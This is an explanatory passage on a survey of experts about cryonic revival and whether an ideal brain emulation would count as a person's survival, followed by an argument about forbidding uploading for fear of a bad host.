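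Respondents had to assume that preservation organisations had survived and that technology had advanced as far as needed, so these figures are not the chances that a particular customer will wake. The respondents were conference speakers and people in the researchers' professional networks, and 24 of the 46 people invited didn't answer. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people in the field are likely to be optimistic, partly because some have money at stake.

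The survey also asked whether an ideal emulation would count as revival and let the person's experience continue. Of the 22 respondents, 16 (73%) at least leaned towards yes, including 13 who mostly or fully expected it. Five leaned against it or rejected it, and one was unsure. Philosophers are more divided about a similar case, in which a machine destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. In a survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 40% of philosophers called this death and 35% called it survival.

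McKenzie and colleagues, citing Thau, say that people might worry more about the danger of a bad host if they believe the emulation would be them. That is true of self-interested fear. Someone who thinks an emulation would be a different person has nothing to gain from being uploaded, but she might still cause that other person to exist and suffer by leaving a brain behind.

She therefore has good reason to forbid uploading. Someone who believes she would survive it might also forbid it if she greatly fears a bad host. A custodian that honors such an instruction can refuse to hand over her brain to anyone who wants to scan it. A thief or a hostile government would ignore the instruction, so it protects against unwanted uploading only while the brain stays with a custodian that honors it.
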